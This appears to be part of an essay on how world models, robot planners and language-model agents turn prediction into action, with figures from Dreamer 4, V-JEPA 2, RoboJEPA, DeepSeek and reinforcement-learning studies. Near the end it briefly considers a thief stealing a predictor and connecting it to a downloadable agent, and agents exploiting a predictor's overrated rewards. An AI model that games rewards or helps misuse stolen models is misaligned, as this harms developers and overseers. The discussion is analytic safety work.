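In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced practice in the game with simulation. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned an action-conditioned model from 2,541 hours of logged Minecraft play, then practised only inside that model. In hour-long games, following a list of intermediate tasks written by the researchers, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game itself.

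Learning to predict the game also helped with imitation. A clone that started from the world model played better than one that started from Gemma 3, a Google image-and-text model trained on far more data.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how many recorded actions a world model needs. They gave it all 2,541 hours of video but the actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. With ten hours of actions, the figures were 53% and 75%. The model could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game where it had seen only video. These tests measured the accuracy of predicted images, not success at the game, and the agent that found diamonds had the actions for all 2,541 hours.

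A third agent, an earlier version of Dreamer, started with no human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it learned its world model from its own play and that every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) equates this to about 1,400 hours of play.

| Agent | Video without actions | Recorded play with actions | Practice in the game | Diamonds |
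|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours | about 200,000 hours | almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| Dreamer 4 | none | 2,541 hours | none | 0.7% of 60-minute games |
| Earlier Dreamer | none | none | 1,400 hours | found by every copy during training |

The earlier Dreamer had an easier task, because it could read its inventory directly and craft an item with a single command. VPT and Dreamer 4 had to drag items around menus with a mouse. Much of what VPT gained from human video may therefore have been the ability to operate the controls well enough to start earning rewards. The gap between VPT and Dreamer 4 suggests that practice in the real game still helped a great deal, although the two agents differed in many other ways.

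### Sixty-two hours of robot data

Robots can't practise for 200,000 hours as easily as a game-playing program can, so roboticists have a stronger reason to rely on prediction. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a scene. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The recordings were not labelled with the robot's task or whether it had succeeded.

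A planner chose the arm's movements by searching for those whose predicted result looked most like a photograph of the goal. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed none of the data. The arm always reached the right position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It moved the cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. Each percentage is based on 20 attempts.

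The robot data amounted to less than 0.01% of the video, which is impressive evidence for transfer. But people helped the planner by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages, as well as the goal, for the tasks that involved moving an object. They also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked.

More video did not guarantee better control. Assran and colleagues further trained Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that had learned from 20 million hours of video, on the same robot recordings. It then failed at every attempt to move an object. Its slowness may be part of the reason, since it took four minutes to choose each movement even when it compared only a tenth as many candidates.

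Meta released a successor to V-JEPA 2 in October 2026. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) used 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2. With the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, a real arm grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50% and moved it to a new place in 27%. The last figure isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2's 80%, because RoboJEPA's planner received a photograph of only the final state and had to work out the intermediate stages itself.

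RoboJEPA also provides some of the best evidence that better prediction leads to better control. Zholus and colleagues kept the planner the same and varied only the predictor's size and training. In simulation, skills appeared one after another as training compute increased. The planner could move the arm after about 10²⁰ training operations, carry an object after 3 × 10²⁰, and get around an obstacle after about 10²¹. Pushing an object even slightly towards its target took about 10²².

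This progression depended on how far ahead the models were trained to predict. When they were trained to predict only two steps ahead, some small models were better than larger ones at getting around the obstacle. With training extended to ten steps, success rose with compute, consistent with the earlier finding that accuracy over several steps predicts control better than accuracy over one.

The design of the part that handles actions matters too. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) replaced only that part of a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the video model, and success on robot-arm tasks rose from 35.2% to 58.3%. A full redesign reached 86.1%.

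Reliability on a wide range of tasks takes far more action data. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) tested a world-action model on 100 tasks in unfamiliar scenes. Increasing the fully labelled robot demonstrations from 300 to 30,000 hours raised the model's success rate from 17.1% to 44.1% on one robot and from 13.4% to 31.1% on another. On the first robot, each tenfold increase added an average of 13.5 points. Thirty thousand hours is about 15 years of full-time work for one person, so another tenfold increase would be expensive.

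People can collect cheaper data with handheld grippers that record their movements. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used 47,000 hours of data, of which about 15,000 came from these grippers and only 10,000 from robots. Its model succeeded in 40% of attempts at three real tasks, compared with 23% for the best rival. A few dozen hours of data can connect a video predictor to a robot arm, but tens of thousands of hours have not yet made robots reliable in unfamiliar places.

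### Reading actions from a frozen predictor

V-JEPA 2's planner starts with random movements and lets the world model judge them. A predictor's internal features might also indicate which movements are worth trying. To find out, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, froze a small world model and trained a tiny network to guess a sequence of actions from the model's features of the current image and the goal image. The tiny network had about half a million parameters, and training it took about three minutes at most. They used the guess in two ways, either carrying it out directly or giving it to a planner as a starting point:

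| Task | Guess alone | Planner alone, 128 candidates | Planner starting from the guess, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 28.2% | 58.8% | 80.6% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 68.0% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| Steering through a doorway | 75.6% | 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Positioning a two-jointed arm | 7.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |

The guess alone did better than the planner alone on two of the four tasks. Combining them did best on all four, even though the combination's planner compared only a quarter as many candidates. Wang and colleagues mostly recovered nothing when they tried to read single actions from an untrained network of the same design, so the useful information came from learning to predict.

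The features indicated the next action better when the goal was near than when it was far away. In the doorway task, a small network using them could explain 99% of the variation in actions when the goal was one step away, but only 9% when it was 25 steps away. In the cube task, the drop was much smaller, from 74% to 63%.

This is strong evidence that a model that predicts the effects of actions can also suggest actions with little further training. It is much weaker evidence about passive predictors, because the frozen model had already trained on recorded actions from the same tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested replacing the model's vision component with DINOv2, a network that had learned only from images. The guesses still helped, but the planner never got above 15% on the block-pushing task.

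The tiny network also needed good action data. When random actions replaced the real ones in a quarter of the recorded episodes, success in the cube task fell from 83.0% to 52.7%, almost as low as without any guesses. On real robots, successes rose with the guesses from 10 to 14 out of 40 attempts in one task and from 12 to 18 in another, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

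### Language models from 2023 to 2026

A language model needs much less help to connect predictions with actions. As Zhu points out, text from the internet describes what people do and what happens as a result, so a model can learn about both by learning to predict the next word. Computer commands are also text, and a model trained on enough of them can write its own.

The strong text predictors of 2023 made poor agents. GPT-4 had most of its factual knowledge before any further training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after. Yet in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test that uses realistic websites, an agent built on GPT-4 completed 14% of tasks, while people completed 78%. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best model solved only 2% of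 2,294 real software problems.

Some of this failure came from the scaffold. The original SWE-bench test gave a model some files and asked it to write a solution in one go. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues let the same model search the files, edit them and run programs, and it solved 12.5%. Nobody had retrained the model, so it must already have had the ability to solve those extra problems, though it still failed on seven out of eight problems overall.

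The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built several models on nearly the same pretraining, so comparing them gives a fairly clean picture of what further training adds. The release notes for DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) compare it with a version from March. V3.1 was trained on about 6% more text, mainly to prepare it for longer documents, and received more training for agent work. It scored 66.0% on a checked subset of SWE-bench, up from 45.4%, and 31.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, up from 13.3%.

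A third model in the comparison, R1-0528, had received extensive reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. It scored only 44.6% and 5.7%, so training a model to reason does not automatically make it a better agent. All three models had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparison understates how far a pure predictor is from a competent agent.

Agents have improved greatly since then, and METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to half a day or more. A model can also gain some competence from training on a small number of records of a good agent at work. In *AgentTuning* (2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on ordinary conversations and 1,866 records of agents at work, mostly GPT-4. The largest version did about as well as GPT-3.5 on unfamiliar agent tasks, though that was a low standard even in 2023.

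### How much computing power goes into post-training

Developers have been using a growing share of their computing power for post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that turning GPT-3 into an assistant took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain it. DeepSeek reported 147,000 hours of processor time for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, or about 5% of the 2.8 million hours for the model it started from. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company said post-training took more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale".

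These numbers are only a rough guide to how hard it is to turn a predictor into an agent. They cover training for conversation, mathematics and safety as well as agent work, but omit the work of building practice environments and scoring methods. They also reflect what developers chose to spend, which can be far more than the minimum, because a company may continue post-training for further improvements long after the model has become a usable agent.

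Even so, the trend affects how much a stolen predictor is worth. Someone who already has the predictor avoids about 95% of the total computing cost if post-training costs 5% as much as pretraining, but only half if the two cost the same.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use the ones it has more reliably. The usual test is to let a model attempt the same problem many times. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

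1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate per attempt to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution before this training.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Training had made the model more consistent but less likely to find unusual solutions. By contrast, training on the output of a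 stronger model did add new abilities.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer, over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, performance improved little or even declined, as Yue and colleagues had found.

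ProRL's model had already learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model, so it was not a pure predictor either. Success on previously unsolved tasks also doesn't always mean that a model has learned something new about the world. In the ALFWorld audit, even a model trained with coin-flip rewards, which can't teach anything about the game, solved many tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts before training.

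The two sides disagree partly because they count abilities differently. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 2% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so no feasible number of attempts would reveal the ability. If each step earns its own reward, reinforcement learning can raise the success rate per step to 90%, and the model then completes the task 35% of the time. One could say that training brought out ten existing abilities or that it created a new one.

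In VPT, reinforcement learning that started from the original clone got as far as mining iron ore and building furnaces, but never learned to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues think the clone smelted too rarely to be rewarded for it. When it started from a clone trained further on videos of the early game, the same method learned to smelt iron and went on to make diamond pickaxes. A predictor with broad knowledge therefore makes reinforcement learning much more productive, but the method can still get stuck on a single step that the predictor almost never tries.

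### Tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score the results, which is much harder for a business strategy than for a program. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

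If the gap between programming and strategy is real, it is evidence that agent training accounts for much of the recent progress. Better prediction of text in general should help with both, whereas reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer. But the gap could also exist because developers chose more text about code and mathematics for pretraining, or because open-ended work is harder to do well.

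A very good predictor could narrow the gap by supplying rewards for work that no program can check. However, the agent would also learn to produce bad strategies that the predictor overrates.

### Why the contributions are hard to separate

The leading systems of 2026 are better predictors and better trained as agents than those of 2023. They also have better scaffolds and more computing power per task. Because these all improved together, a chart of agents' progress can't show how much each contributed.

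There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between prediction and reinforcement learning. VPT's clone never found a diamond, and reinforcement learning from a random network did not learn to collect logs reliably. Training the clone with reinforcement learning produced an agent that found diamonds in almost 20% of games. Both were necessary, so no specific share of that 20% can be attributed to prediction.

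Researchers could use open models to measure how much a better predictor helps when the agent training stays the same. They would give weak and strong predictors the same agent training and scaffold, and also test both without the training. RoboJEPA comes close to this experiment for robots, and better predictors helped considerably there.

### From human behaviour to facts

Most of these systems started from records of behaviour. VPT learned from recordings of players, language models learned from text that people wrote, and much of V-JEPA 2's training video shows people doing things. A system trained on such records already produces actions, or text that can serve as actions, and reinforcement learning can make the successful ones more likely. Scientist AI's Predictor would only return probabilities for statements that someone else supplies, so reinforcement learning would have no behaviour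 to strengthen. To build an agent from it, a developer would have to train a separate policy or use a planner.

The robot planners are therefore the closest match. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA have no policy, and they reach goals without training on rewards. But only a few numbers are needed to describe each movement of their robot arm, so a planner can start from random candidates, whereas random sentences would almost never amount to a sensible plan. However, the Predictor would not need anything comparable to the 62 hours of robot data for work on a computer, because language already has names for the actions.

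For these reasons, the amount of post-training a language model needs is a poor estimate of how much training it would take to turn a predictor of facts into an agent. It could take more, because there is no behaviour to start from, or less, because the Predictor's own estimates could show which steps of an attempt were useful.

A thief might avoid most of this further training by connecting the Predictor to an agent that anyone can download. The thief's gain would then depend on how much the Predictor improved that agent. In the World-in-World tests of robotic manipulation, a video model helped a weak decision-maker much more than a strong one. LawZero could not safely build Bengio's planned agent this way, because an existing agent would keep whatever goals its training had given it.
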